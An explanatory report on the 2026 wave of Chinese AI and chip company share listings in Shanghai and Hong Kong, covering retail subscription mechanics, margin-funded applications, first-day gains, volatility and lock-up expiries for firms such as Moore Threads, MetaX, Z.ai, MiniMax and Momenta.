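# Retail investor frenzy over Chinese AI stock listings in mid-2026

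## What was reported in July 2026, and how Chinese share sales work

In mid-2026, retail investors in mainland China and Hong Kong applied in very large numbers for shares in newly listed companies tied to artificial intelligence (AI). Retail investors are individuals who buy shares with their own money, unlike funds, insurers and other institutions. Some of the companies develop AI models, and others make memory chips, circuit boards or robots. All of them were holding initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public at a set offer price, before the shares trade on an exchange. *China's AI IPO wave fuels retail frenzy as investors anticipate more listings*, published by the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia (CNA) on 30 July 2026, described renewed interest in a wave of AI listings by companies that wanted fresh capital for growth, although many of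 them still made losses.

Three days earlier, the memory-chip maker CXMT had begun trading in Shanghai after the year's largest mainland share sale. The wider market was falling. The STAR 50 index tracks fifty large companies on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies. It lost 25.9% in July but was still 21.7% higher than at the start of the year, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's monthly newsletter (2026). People were applying for new shares in the same weeks that holders of older technology shares took heavy losses.

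Investors had good reason to expect more listings. KPMG's mid-year review, *Chinese Mainland and Hong Kong IPO Markets* (2026), counts 443 companies with public applications to list in Hong Kong as of 26 June, about twice as many as a year before, and more than 500 including confidential filings. Technology, media and telecoms companies made up a third of that queue. Another 445 applicants, including some property and infrastructure trusts, were waiting to list on the mainland. Losses were also no longer much of an obstacle. In June the mainland regulator promised to open one of the STAR Market's listing routes to developers of large AI models, according to Xinhua's *Tech sector accounts for over 30 pct of A-share market cap* (2026).

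### Who the retail investors are

*A股股民超过2.5亿* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 金融时报, gives official figures from the national clearing house's yearbook. The mainland market had 250.67 million investors at the end of 2025, 99.76% of them individuals. Almost 13.9 million had joined during the year. Investors in this market mostly hold A-shares, which are shares in Chinese companies, traded in yuan on a mainland exchange.

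Individuals' share of trading is a more useful number than a headcount, which includes people who opened an account years ago and never use it, but the official figure is old. Caixin's *Retail Investors’ Share of Chinese Stock Markets Falls Below 70%* (2022) reported a statement that year by a vice chairman of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the mainland's market regulator. He said that retail investors' share of trading by value had dropped below 70% for the first time in 2021, compared with about 10% in the United States. Press reports often put the Chinese figure higher, at up to 90%. China Daily's *CSRC chairman outlines strengthening oversight of algorithmic trading* (2026), which covered remarks by CSRC chairman Wu Qing in June 2026, described individuals only as the majority of market participants. It is safe to say that individuals do most of the trading, but a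 more exact claim would need newer data.

By the summer of 2026, much of that trading was in technology shares. Yicai's *Chinese Equity Market Turnover Doubles in First Half on Tech Stocks* (2026) puts turnover on the mainland exchanges at 317.5 trillion yuan in the first half of the year, 96% more than a year earlier. Of the twenty most actively traded companies, sixteen supplied AI computing in some way, and only one, a mining group, was outside technology and new energy.

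Ma (2026), in *Tech stocks capture China’s elderly retail investors amid faith in AI, chips*, interviewed Fang Yan'an, a buyer in his late 70s who has traded A-shares for more than thirty years. Fang believed in the industry because the government backs it and other countries compete in it, and he was ready to hold his shares for the long term. He also chased rallies, which is hard to reconcile with holding for the long term, and described that tactic with the remark that "foam is the best bit of a beer".

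Investors like Fang gather at weekends on the pavement of Guangdong Road in Shanghai, by the entrance to a subway station, to swap tips and argue about strategy. People call this well-known gathering the street stock salon. Ren (2025), in *Mom-and-Pop Investors Throng Shanghai’s ‘Street Stock Salon’ as Market Hits Decade High*, traces it to the early 1990s, when the Shanghai exchange had just opened and investors met in nearby restaurants and cafés. Ren found it packed on a hot Sunday in August 2025. A self-taught expert was pitching his trading skills to passers-by, and a market veteran was warning younger investors that every rally carries risks.

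Not everyone at such a gathering could have bought these shares. To trade on the STAR Market or apply for shares in its IPOs, an individual needs two years of trading experience and an average of at least 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) in cash and securities over the previous twenty trading days. Smaller savers can invest in the board only through funds. In November 2026 Wu put the number of fund holders at more than 800 million, according to 东方财富网's *吴清在上海最新发声，关系到2亿多股票投资者* (2026). The retail investors who enter STAR Market lotteries are therefore better-off and more experienced than the average account holder.

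### A share sale in Shanghai, step by step

Retail investors have no say in the offer price. The company and its underwriter, the investment bank that runs the sale, invite professional institutions such as fund managers, insurers and brokers to submit bids, each with a price and a quantity. The underwriter discards the highest bids, up to about 3% of the total quantity, then calculates averages and medians of the remaining bids. The final price normally does not exceed the lowest of these figures. A company that wants to set a higher price must publish a special risk warning.

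Under these rules, an institution that bids too low gets no shares, and neither does one whose bid is among the very highest. Everyone in between pays the same final price. Institutions therefore do best to guess what others will bid and stay close to it, even if they think the shares are worth far more. The STAR Market has had no fixed cap on IPO prices since it opened in 2019, but the bidding rules have a similar effect. The broker Interactive Brokers, in a market note, attributes China's dramatic first-day surges to regulators who cap IPO prices, which describes the STAR Market only loosely. When the offer price is well below what the public would pay, a large first-day gain (the rise from the offer price to the first day's close) is almost certain.

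Suppose a company will have one billion shares after its IPO and sells 100 million of them. It may first set aside 20 million for strategic investors, such as state funds, business partners and its own employees, who commit in advance. A company of this size initially gives at least 80% of the remaining 80 million to the institutions that took part in the bidding, so they get at least 64 million shares and the public gets at most 16 million.

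A **clawback** is a rule that moves shares from institutions to retail investors when retail demand is high. Demand is measured by the subscription multiple, which is the number of shares a group of investors applied for divided by the number on offer to that group. On the STAR Market, 5% of the non-strategic shares usually move to the public if the public multiple is above 50, and 10% if it is above 100. Popular sales easily pass 100. In the example, the 10% shift gives the public another 8 million shares, for a total of 24 million, and leaves institutions with 56 million. Individual sales can depart from these proportions, but even after the clawback, retail investors usually get well under a third of the shares sold.

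To enter the lottery for a Shanghai listing, an investor must have held Shanghai-listed shares worth an average of at least 10,000 yuan over the twenty trading days ending two days before the application date. Every 5,000 yuan of holdings gives one entry, and each entry is for 500 shares, up to a limit of one-thousandth of the public portion. Someone with 100,000 yuan in Shanghai shares therefore has twenty entries. The allotment rate in Shanghai is the chance that one entry wins. If the rate is 0.02%, an investor with twenty entries has a chance of about 0.4%, or one in 250, of getting any shares.

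Only applicants who win shares have to pay. The exchange publishes the winning numbers two trading days after the application date, and winners must have the money in their accounts by the end of that day. Anyone who wins and fails to pay three times within twelve months loses the right to apply for six months. Until 2016, every applicant had to deposit the full amount beforehand, so a busy week of IPOs could freeze trillions of yuan. A very large sale can still tie up a lot of cash under the present system. CXMT's required tens of billions of yuan from retail investors, according to Caixin's *ChangXin IPO Tests China’s Market Liquidity After Drawing Heavy Retail Demand* (2026).

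Applying is free, and applicants owe nothing unless they are allotted shares, so almost everyone who qualifies applies for as much as the rules allow. As a result, the public portion of a sale is usually oversubscribed thousands of times. That multiple depends mainly on how many qualified people applied and how many shares they already owned, and it is a poor measure of how much money people were willing to risk.

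A new share has no price limit for its first five trading days. If the price moves 30% from the day's opening price, trading stops for ten minutes, and it stops again at 60%. From the sixth day, a STAR Market share can rise or fall by at most 20% a day.

Few shares are available to trade in those five days. Lock-ups bar founders from selling for three years and strategic investors for at least one, and they usually cover about a tenth of the institutional portion for six months. In the example above, that leaves a free float (the shares that can be traded) of some 74 million shares, or 7.4% of the company. With millions of would-be buyers and so few shares, modest sums can move the price a long way. The company's market value is that price multiplied by all one billion shares, though holders of the other 93% could hardly find buyers at that price.

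### A share sale in Hong Kong, step by step

Companies listing in Hong Kong first secure large buyers called cornerstone investors, which are funds, insurers or industrial groups. The company promises them shares before the sale opens to anyone else and names them in the prospectus. In return, they agree to pay the final offer price, whatever it is, and not to sell, normally for six months. Their presence is meant to reassure other investors, and it also shrinks the free float.

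Over several days, banks then collect orders from institutions around the world, while the public applies for shares through brokers or online. The company and its banks set the price after seeing the institutional orders, usually within a range or below a maximum given in the prospectus.

Since August 2025, companies have had to choose between two ways of dividing the shares. Under Mechanism A, the public portion starts at 5% of the offering, and a clawback raises it to 15% if the public multiple reaches 15, to 25% at a multiple of 50, and to 35% at 100. Under Mechanism B, the company fixes the public portion in advance, anywhere from 10% to 60%, with no clawback. The older rules could raise the public portion to as much as 50%, so the change left institutions with more of the shares in the most sought-after sales. Several AI companies listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, a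 route for specialist technology firms that may have little revenue. The clawback for these listings stops at 20%.

Hong Kong has no entry requirement like Shanghai's, so anyone with a brokerage account can apply for a single lot of shares. Allotment usually favours small applications. The exchange splits the public portion into two equal pools, one for applications of up to HK$5 million and one for larger ones. When a sale is heavily oversubscribed, the smallest applicants enter a ballot for one lot each. Trading begins about two business days after pricing, with no daily price limit at any stage.

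The most important difference from Shanghai is that applicants must put up money for the whole application and get back whatever the allotment does not use. Brokers lend clients most of the sum for the few days between application and refund, often at little or no interest. Guidance from the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), Hong Kong's market regulator, requires brokers to collect at least a tenth of the application's value from the client, so clients can apply for up to ten times their own cash. Brokers can lend on these terms because the settlement system that Hong Kong introduced in November 2023 no longer requires them to hand over the full value of their clients' applications, only enough to cover the most shares those clients could receive. Much of the lending therefore involves no transfer of cash.

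A hypothetical example shows how borrowing raises the subscription multiple. A company offers HK$2 billion of shares and sets aside 5%, or HK$100 million, for the public. A thousand people each have HK$200,000 to invest. If they apply with only their own money, applications total HK$200 million and the multiple is 2. If each also borrows nine times that amount and applies for HK$2 million, applications total HK$2 billion and the multiple is 20, even though the number of investors and their savings haven't changed.

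Under Mechanism A, a multiple of 20 also triggers the first step of the clawback, which increases the public portion from HK$100 million to HK$300 million. The thousand applicants then receive an average of HK$300,000 of shares each, which is more than they own, and have to sell at once or find the rest of the money. People borrow because they expect a multiple in the hundreds or thousands and a tiny allotment. As long as that holds, someone who applies only with savings gets fewer shares than those who borrow, so borrowing spreads even among people who aren't enthusiastic about the company. A Hong Kong multiple of 1,000 is evidence that many people expected a first-day gain, but it doesn't mean they had a thousand times the money needed to buy the shares on offer.

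### Who can buy where

Mainland residents who meet the conditions above can enter Shanghai's lotteries and trade the shares afterwards. Mainland residents can apply for Hong Kong IPOs only if they already have money and an account outside the mainland, because currency controls bar them from sending money abroad to buy securities outside approved channels. The main approved channel is Stock Connect, which links the Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hong Kong exchanges and lets investors on one side buy certain shares on the other. Investors can use it to trade shares but not to apply for IPOs, and mainland individuals need 500,000 yuan in their accounts to use it.

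A newly listed Hong Kong company also has to wait for admission to the list of eligible shares. Admission can affect the price a great deal because it brings in a new group of buyers. In April, The Star's *China’s new AI stocks drive volatility in Asia* (2026) warned that swings in the new AI shares, already among the most volatile in the region, could intensify as some moved towards inclusion.

Hong Kong residents can apply for any IPO in their own city. They can also buy many mainland shares through Stock Connect, but only professional institutions can use it to buy shares on the STAR Market. Individuals from Hong Kong could not enter the lottery for a company such as CXMT or buy its shares directly later, unless they lived on the mainland and held an account there.

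Foreigners face similar limits. Licensed foreign institutions can bid in mainland IPOs, but foreign individuals mostly buy in Hong Kong. In the first weeks of the year, for example, South Korean retail investors bought a net $21 million of shares in the AI developer MiniMax, which had listed in Hong Kong in January, but only $3.5 million of their favourite mainland-listed stock (The Korea Times, 2026). Chan (2026) points out in *China's AI-fueled IPO boom hits $54 billion this year* that these limits are also a reason why so many mainland companies list a second time in Hong Kong.

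Investors from outside the mainland therefore account for a small share of trading in Shanghai. Trading through the link into Shanghai averaged 168 billion yuan a day in July 2026, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, compared with daily A-share turnover of 1,260 billion yuan. The link's share is about 7%, rather than the 13% these figures suggest, because its total counts both purchases and sales while turnover counts each trade once. Mainland investors overwhelmingly determine first-day prices on the STAR Market.

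### The sums raised in 2026

| Exchange and period | IPOs | Sum raised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, all of 2025 | 42 | 81.3 billion yuan | Shanghai Stock Exchange |
| Shanghai, January to July 2026 | 21 | 98.2 billion yuan | Shanghai Stock Exchange |
| Hong Kong, all of 2025 | 115 | HK$286.9 billion | KPMG |
| Hong Kong, January to June 2026 | 85 | HK$209.9 billion | KPMG |

In the first seven months of 2026, companies raised more money on the Shanghai exchange than in all of 2025, with half as many share sales. They raised 67.6 billion yuan in July alone, and nearly all of that went to CXMT. Without CXMT's sale, 2026 would have looked like a quiet year in Shanghai. KPMG's mainland total of 100.5 billion yuan for the first half isn't comparable with these figures, because it covers all three mainland exchanges and includes property and infrastructure trusts, several of which were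 among the ten largest offerings.

Hong Kong's growth was much broader. Companies raised HK$209.9 billion (about $27 billion) there in six months, 92% more than in the first half of 2025. Chan reports that by the end of August, companies had raised over $54 billion in Hong Kong and Shanghai combined, or roughly 21% of the world total, on a count that includes secondary listings. Nasdaq's share was about 55%, including the giant IPO of the rocket company SpaceX.

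Only some of this money went to AI companies. Victory Giant, which makes circuit boards, had the largest Hong Kong sale of the half-year, at HK$23.1 billion, followed by a pig breeder and a soft-drinks company. MiniMax raised HK$5.5 billion, less than half of what the pig breeder raised. Thirteen listings under Chapter 18C, the route for specialist technology companies, raised HK$29.8 billion in total, compared with no such listings in the first half of 2025.

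## The listings that set expectations: Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Z.ai and MiniMax

People who applied for new shares in July 2026 had reason to expect a quick profit. Five prominent Chinese AI companies had listed between 5 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, and all five closed above their offer prices on the first day. Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren design graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Investors hoped these three companies would fill the gap that the US chipmaker Nvidia had left in China. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and MiniMax develop AI models.

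| Company, exchange and first day | Offer price | Raised in the IPO | Retail subscription multiple | First-day close | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads, Shanghai, 5 December 2025 | 114.28 yuan | $1.1 billion | 2,750 | 600.50 yuan (+425%) | about 273 yuan, early December 2026 |
| MetaX, Shanghai, 17 December 2025 | 104.66 yuan | $600 million | 2,986 | 829.90 yuan (+693%) | about 390 yuan, 27 November 2026 |
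| Biren, Hong Kong, 2 January 2026 | HK$19.60 | $717 million | over 2,300 | HK$34.46 (+76%) | HK$20.10, 30 October 2026 |
| Z.ai, Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | HK$116.20 | $558 million | about 1,160 | HK$131.50 (+13%) | HK$329.40, during trading on 24 November 2026 |
| MiniMax, Hong Kong, 9 January 2026 | HK$165 | $619 million | about 1,840 | HK$345 (+109%) | HK$175.20, during trading on 7 December 2026 |

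### Two lotteries in Shanghai

Moore Threads opened at 650 yuan, 469% above its offer price, according to Xinhua's *Chinese GPU developer sees stock price surge on market debut* (2025). It reached 688 yuan in early trading, the 502% gain reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Shares in Chinese Nvidia challenger surge on debut* (2025), and closed at 600.50 yuan. The price then climbed to a peak of 941.08 yuan on the fifth trading day, according to Yicai Global's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker’s First Share Unlock* (2026). That was the last day before the STAR Market's daily price limit applied. 苏 (2026), in *摩尔线程绕不开“解禁潮”*, recalls that the company tried to calm buyers with a notice about its continuing losses and about new products that had yet to earn much.

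Free Malaysia Today reported retail orders for MetaX at more than 4,000 times the supply, while Invezz's *MetaX shares surge in Shanghai debut* (2025) reported 2,750 times. The clawback probably explains the gap. In a sale with the usual proportions, it enlarges the public portion by half, which would reduce a multiple of about 4,125 to 2,750. The lower figure is the useful one for an applicant, because it means one entry in 2,750 won.

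MetaX followed twelve days later, and even more people wanted its shares. Reuters' *MetaX soars 700% in debut as China AI chips push lures investors* reported that they opened at 700 yuan and rose as high as 895 yuan during the day. They closed at 829.90 yuan. Reuters quoted Yang Tingwu, a fund manager, who called it another Chinese IPO tale "that turns a crow into a phoenix". *Chinese AI Chipmaker MetaX Skyrockets in Shanghai Stock Market Debut* (Dou, 2025) reported that the company had sold only 40.1 million shares, for about 4.2 billion yuan.

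A winning entry for 500 Moore Threads shares cost 57,140 yuan and showed a profit of about 243,000 yuan at the first day's close. For MetaX the profit was about 363,000 yuan. An investor with 50,000 yuan of Shanghai shares had ten entries in each lottery and about a 0.7% chance of winning at least once across the two. Averaged over everyone in that position, the two lotteries were worth about 2,100 yuan per person, or 4% of the required holding, in under two weeks, and those who lost paid nothing. This made the lotteries attractive even to people with no opinion about GPUs.

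Buying on the first day of trading was much riskier. An investor who bought Moore Threads at the opening price and held the shares was down 8% by the close, up 45% at the following week's peak, and down about 58% in early December 2026.

### Three debuts in Hong Kong

Biren gave Hong Kong investors their first chance to buy shares in a GPU specialist. *AI chip designer Biren’s shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (Cha and Li, 2026) reported that the shares rose nearly 119% during the day and closed up 76%. Anyone who bought at the day's high had lost about a fifth of their money by the close. Hong Kong listings of at least $700 million had risen by a weighted average of nearly 23% on their first day between 2020 and 2025, so Biren's gain was exceptional for the city, but it was small next to those of Moore Threads and MetaX.

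The retail multiple of more than 2,300 isn't comparable to the similarly large Shanghai figures, because Hong Kong applicants could borrow to apply.

Cha and Li expected Biren's strong start to help Z.ai and MiniMax, the two AI model developers due to list the following week. Z.ai gained a modest 13% on its first day. It rose another 20.6% on its second, while MiniMax gained 109% on its first, according to BOL News' *MiniMax leads China’s AI IPO wave with blockbuster market debut*. People who sold Z.ai at the first close missed most of the early profit. BOL News put MiniMax's proceeds at $619 million, or about HK$4.8 billion. KPMG's figure of HK$5.5 billion is about 15% higher, which matches the extra shares that banks in a Hong Kong IPO can usually sell shortly after listing.

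Other companies hurried to follow, and The Wire China (2026) counted six Chinese AI and chip companies that listed in Hong Kong in January, raising a total of $3.6 billion. Demand was still strong in the spring, when Manycore, a Hangzhou company that makes 3D design software, made its debut. Lightelligence, which builds computing hardware that uses light, began trading on 28 April after selling HK$2.5 billion of shares. Cheng (2026) notes in *Deal Analysis* that it priced them at HK$183.20, the top of a range that started at HK$166.60. Pricing at the top of the range also points to strong demand from institutions.

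### Why the prices swing so much

In early April, GMT Eight's *Narrative Drives Everything* (2026) ranked Asian companies worth more than $10 billion by their annualised volatility over 90 days, and recently listed Chinese AI companies took five of the top ten places. Annualised volatility is the standard deviation of a share's daily returns over the period, multiplied by about 16, the square root of the number of trading days in a year. A daily standard deviation of 1.5% therefore gives an annualised volatility of about 24%, and 6% gives about 95%.

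In March, the gap between MiniMax's highest and lowest price of the day averaged about 14 percentage points, and Z.ai's about 13. The average for Alibaba, a much larger and older technology company, was 3.6, or about a quarter of MiniMax's.

One cause is the small free float. Nine months after MetaX listed, investors could trade only 18.53 million of its 400.1 million shares, or 4.6%, according to 财联社's *沐曦股份将迎解禁大考，规模相当于流通盘的75%* (2026). At the mid-September price of about 489 yuan, the tradable shares were worth 9 billion yuan and the whole company 196 billion yuan.

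If new buyers want 450 million yuan of those shares, about a twentieth of the float, and most holders would rather wait, the price has to rise until enough of them agree to sell. If that takes a 10% rise, MetaX's market value increases by almost 20 billion yuan, more than forty times what the buyers spent. A few determined sellers can reduce the market value just as quickly. The same orders would barely move the share price of a company with a large float.

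Large funds also tend to dampen price swings. They usually have an estimate of what a company is worth, so they sell when the price rises far above it and buy when the price falls far below. These listings had few such holders. GMT Eight put the share of MiniMax held by institutions that must report their holdings at about 9.3%. The average was about 13% for Asia's five most volatile stocks, compared with roughly 50% for established companies such as Tencent and Alibaba. These figures understate professional involvement because hedge funds don't have to report small positions, so retail investors didn't necessarily hold the other 91% of MiniMax.

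Many traders also had short horizons. Daniel So, a strategist at Goldhorse Capital Management, told GMT Eight that clients preferred to hold Z.ai and MiniMax only briefly because long-term profits were so uncertain. GMT Eight adds that admission to Stock Connect might make the swings worse because mainland investors tend to buy shares that are already rising.

These companies would have been volatile even with a large float and patient shareholders. Most of their value depended on profits that might arrive years later, if at all, so a single piece of news could greatly change estimates of what they were worth. IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reported that shares in Z.ai and MiniMax fell sharply in October when their rival Moonshot AI presented a new model.

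### Market values and revenue

Z.ai had the most dramatic rise. On 22 June 2026, after it released a new flagship model and its founder commented on the gap between Chinese and American AI, its shares rose more than 40% during the day and its market value passed HK$1 trillion. The next morning the shares were down 15% at HK$2,052, according to 第一财经's *智谱市值跌破万亿港元* (2026). That puts the 22 June close at about HK$2,410, nearly 21 times the offer price.

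| Company | Market value at or near the peak | Revenue | Profit or loss in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | over 440 billion yuan, December 2025 | 1.74 billion yuan, first half of 2026 | loss of 12 million yuan |
| MetaX | over 360 billion yuan, July 2026 | 1.32 billion yuan, first half of 2026 | profit of 612 million yuan |
| Biren | about HK$173 billion, June 2026 | 1.24 billion yuan, first half of 2026 | a loss, smaller than a year earlier |
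| Z.ai | over HK$1 trillion, June 2026 | 954 million yuan, first half of 2026 | loss of 2.07 billion yuan |
| MiniMax | about HK$300 billion, early April 2026 | $53 million, first nine months of 2025 | loss of $512 million |

The values for MetaX, Biren and MiniMax are estimates, calculated by multiplying a share price by the number of shares. The MiniMax figure is a minimum for its peak value because it is based on GMT Eight's statement that the shares had gained more than 500% by early April. The chip designers' first-half results come from 郑's *沐曦股份迎限售股解禁压力测试，盘中一度涨超5%* (2026), and Z.ai's come from 东方财富网's *智谱(02513)盘中跌超10% 成交额超32亿港元* (2026).

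Only enormous growth could justify investors' valuations of Z.ai and Moore Threads. At HK$1 trillion, or some 870 billion yuan, Z.ai was worth about 450 times its annualized first-half revenue. Moore Threads at its peak was worth about 290 times its 2025 revenue of 1.5 billion yuan.

Changes in valuation inflated both MetaX's profit and MiniMax's loss. 郑 points out that MetaX's investments gained 887 million yuan in value, more than the company's entire pre-tax profit, while its operations used 1.3 billion yuan of cash. GMT Eight gives MiniMax's 2025 net loss as $1.9 billion, but much of this was a non-cash accounting charge on preferred shares, and that charge grew as the company's value rose.

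Growth was very fast. Z.ai's first-half revenue was five times that of a year before. Moore Threads took in 3.29 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 319%, and made a third-quarter profit excluding one-off items, according to 中新经纬's *摩尔线程解禁前夕传来利好* (2026). By early December its market value had dropped to about 128 billion yuan, or roughly 29 times its annualized nine-month revenue. That ratio was a tenth of its peak, and rising revenue contributed nearly as much to the decline as the falling share price did. Buyers at the peak were right about the company's growth but still lost most of their money because they had paid for far more growth than it had yet achieved.

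### The end of the lock-ups

Early investors could not sell during these rallies, but the dates when they could were widely known. Z.ai's first lock-up ended on 8 July and released 25.68 million shares, 5.76% of the total, mostly held by cornerstone investors. The shares closed 13% higher that day, though many people expect a price to fall when a lock-up ends. According to 苏, two common explanations are that some cornerstone investors had promised to stay invested and that the free float was still small. MiniMax's shares, by contrast, plunged on the first trading day after its lock-up ended.

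In Shanghai, the institutions that bought Moore Threads and MetaX at the offer price had to wait nine months, rather than the usual six, to sell the locked part of their allotments. On 7 September, 25.8 million Moore Threads shares became tradable, increasing the float by 85%. The price fell by the daily limit of 20% to about 415 yuan, its lowest close since listing. The institutions still had a paper profit of 264%. A semiconductor veteran whom 苏 interviewed thought it obvious that they would sell after making three or four times their money, whatever the company's results.

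Ten days later MetaX's float grew by 75%. Its shares fell more than 5%, then rose more than 5%. They had already lost a third of their value in the first half of September, so other holders had probably sold before the increase.

### New shares and falling prices

The companies also issued new shares through placings, in which a listed company sells shares to a few selected investors within days, usually at a discount to the market price. Biren's shares reached a record HK$70.75 during trading on 25 June. It completed a placing at HK$46.20 on 8 July, which raised HK$7.07 billion, and another at HK$31.08 on 12 October, which raised HK$4.04 billion. The two placings raised twice as much as the IPO, according to 中国经济网's *壁仞科技港股创新低 共募167亿港元市值4个月蒸发1383亿* (2026).

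On 30 October Biren closed at HK$20.10, barely above its offer price. Investors in the July placing had lost 56%, and those in the October placing had lost 35% in less than three weeks. Placings normally go to professional investors, so professionals misjudged the price as well as retail buyers. China Money Network reported similar pressure on Z.ai and MiniMax after they completed several offerings of their own.

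Z.ai's market value fell back below HK$1 trillion within a day, and it dropped much further during July's general decline in technology shares. By 20 July the shares were at HK$890.50. Pan Helin, an economist who advises China's industry ministry, said in an interview for *智谱股价跌破1000港元关口* (可杨, 2026) that the price was returning towards the company's real value after a shortage of tradable shares had magnified the excitement. Three days earlier, Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model, which topped a coding ranking and weakened the case that Z.ai had a lasting lead. Z.ai was meanwhile pursuing a second listing on the mainland.

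Its shares kept falling in the autumn, along with most of Hong Kong's large new listings. On 24 November they were up 15% early in the morning and down 3% before noon, at HK$329.40, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026). That was 86% below the implied close on 22 June, but still nearly three times the offer price.

MiniMax shares closed at about HK$133 on 3 December, a fifth below their IPO price. The company released a new model, M4, that day, and 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) linked the next morning's jump to it. The shares rose nearly 48% at one point on 4 December but closed up just over 17%, as 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026) reported. They rose again on 7 December, when MiniMax joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index, and stood at HK$175.20 around midday. HK$4.06 billion of shares had already traded that day, according to 伊万 (2026), in *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*.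 This was between 6% and 7% of the company's market value.

Moore Threads faced its largest lock-up expiry on the same date, 7 December, when about 186 million shares, almost 40% of the company, were due to become tradable. That was seven times as many as in September. 第一财经's *12月解禁4771亿元* (2026) valued them at 56.7 billion yuan at the 27 November close, or about 305 yuan each. By 6 December 中新经纬 valued them at 50.7 billion yuan, or about 273 yuan each. An investment fund of the state-owned operator China Mobile said it had no plans to sell for now, and other state-backed shareholders promised to keep holding or to sell in an orderly way. 财新网's *摩尔线程近四成股本迎解禁 多家国资股东表态继续持有* (2026) reported that the company had also announced in November that it would buy back 500 million to 1 billion yuan of its own shares. The maximum amount would buy about 2% of the shares leaving lock-up.

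## Hong Kong in July: Momenta, Luxshare and Zhongji Innolight

Biren, Z.ai and MiniMax had all closed above their offer prices on their first day in Hong Kong in January. Three large listings in July were less rewarding. Retail investors applied for 414 times as many shares as Momenta, a developer of self-driving software, had set aside for them, but its price rose less than 10% on the first day and may not have risen at all. Luxshare and Zhongji Innolight, two electronics suppliers whose shares already traded in Shenzhen, raised much more money but drew much less retail demand, and both closed below their offer prices.

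| | Momenta | Luxshare | Zhongji Innolight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 July | 9 July | 30 July |
| Offer price | HK$295.60 | HK$63.28 | HK$980 |
| Raised, before any extra shares | HK$5.9 billion | HK$24.3 billion | HK$53.4 billion |
| Retail subscription multiple | about 414 | 3.78 | about 10, on early loan figures |
| Offer price compared with Shenzhen shares | no mainland shares | 12% lower | 19% lower |
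| First-day close | a loss, or a gain below 10% | −9.4% or −1.6% (reports differ) | −2% |

### Momenta

Cao Xudong, a former Microsoft researcher, founded Momenta in 2016. The company sells carmakers software that helps cars steer, brake and change lanes, according to *China's Momenta kicks off Hong Kong IPO, targets up to $751 million* (2026). *Momenta goes public in Hong Kong* (Monika, 2026) reports that more than a million cars on the road use the software.

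Momenta was in a stronger commercial position than some of the companies that listed in January. *Momenta正式登陆港交所，募资约68亿港元* (刘, 2026) gives its 2025 revenue as 1.44 billion yuan from development work and 970 million yuan from licences, which had brought in about 20 million yuan two years earlier. Over the same period, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from 17.5% to 71.6%. The offer price valued Momenta at HK$69.6 billion, or about 25 times its 2025 revenue, compared with about 450 times annualized revenue for Z.ai at its June peak.

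Momenta Global's *Announcement of Allotment Results* puts the offering at 19,938,300 shares, with a tenth of them, 1,993,840, for the public. Retail investors applied for 413.6 times the HK$589 million of shares in that public portion. Their applications totaled about HK$244 billion, more than all the companies that listed in Hong Kong in the first half of the year raised together.

Chan (2026), in *China's Momenta IPO oversubscribed 414 times*, reports nearly 210,000 applications. They totalled HK$244 billion, or about HK$1.16 million each on average. The applicants did not have that much money. Under the SFC's guidance, a client could make an average-sized application with HK$116,000 in cash and borrow the rest. The public portion came to about HK$2,800 per application, or nine to ten shares.

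Mechanism B, the option without a clawback, requires at least 10% of the offering to go to the public. Under Mechanism A, a subscription multiple above 100 would have raised the public portion to 35%, giving retail investors three and a half times as many shares and institutions correspondingly fewer.

Institutions also ordered more than HK$100 billion of shares, about 44 times the amount left for them after cornerstone investors had taken theirs. Judging by these figures, the cornerstones appear to have taken about half of the offering. They included Mercedes-Benz, which already owned a stake, the Singaporean state fund GIC, and funds run by BlackRock and Fidelity International. Momenta set its price at HK$295.60 when it opened the sale on 29 June and kept it there despite the demand.

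Momenta did not make the large first-day gain that its fixed price and many unfilled orders had made seem likely. Chan (2026), in *Hong Kong small-cap IPOs struggle as market chases megadeals like Zhipu AI*, counted thirteen companies that began trading the week Momenta did. Five fell below their offer prices on the first day. Only one, the snack maker Qiyunshan Food, opened at double its offer price, and the other seven gained less than 10%. Momenta therefore either fell below its offer price or gained less than 10%. Even a 10% rise would have earned the average applicant less than HK$280, before a 1% brokerage fee.

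The orders had overstated how much stock investors wanted to own, because institutions and retail applicants have much the same reason to ask for more than they want. Once trading starts, the price can rise only if buyers pay more than the offer price with their own money, and many Momenta applicants planned to sell.

### Luxshare and the other listings of that week

Luxshare began trading the next day. It assembles iPhones and AirPods for Apple and is expanding into car electronics and parts for AI data centres, such as connectors and optical modules. It is far larger than any of the AI companies that listed in January, with revenue of 332 billion yuan and a profit of 18 billion yuan in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *“果链巨头”立讯精密港股上市首日破发* (2026). Apple accounted for 57% of its sales, down from 75% in 2023.

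Luxshare Precision (2026) reported gross proceeds of HK$24.27 billion (about $3.1 billion) in its allotment results. The sale was Hong Kong's largest of the year so far. Luxshare priced the shares at the maximum in its prospectus, and cornerstone investors, including GIC and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, took 48.4% of them. Institutional investors ordered 9.46 times the shares offered in the international portion, while retail investors ordered 3.78 times the shares offered to them. All 47,308 retail applicants received shares.

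One of them, a retail investor using the pseudonym Yuanyuan, told his story to the news service 中新经纬 in an article carried by 东方财富网, *“港股年内最大IPO”上市首日破发 中一手浮亏300港元* (2026). On 1 July he saw several new shares on his trading app and applied for one lot of Luxshare, thinking that shares in a leading Apple supplier would be in great demand. He noticed only after winning the lot that the app showed a 100% chance of getting one, and he realised that something was wrong. The shares fell that afternoon in the grey market, where brokers' clients trade new shares just before the listing. By midday on 9 July they were at HK$60, and his lot of 100 shares was down HK$328.

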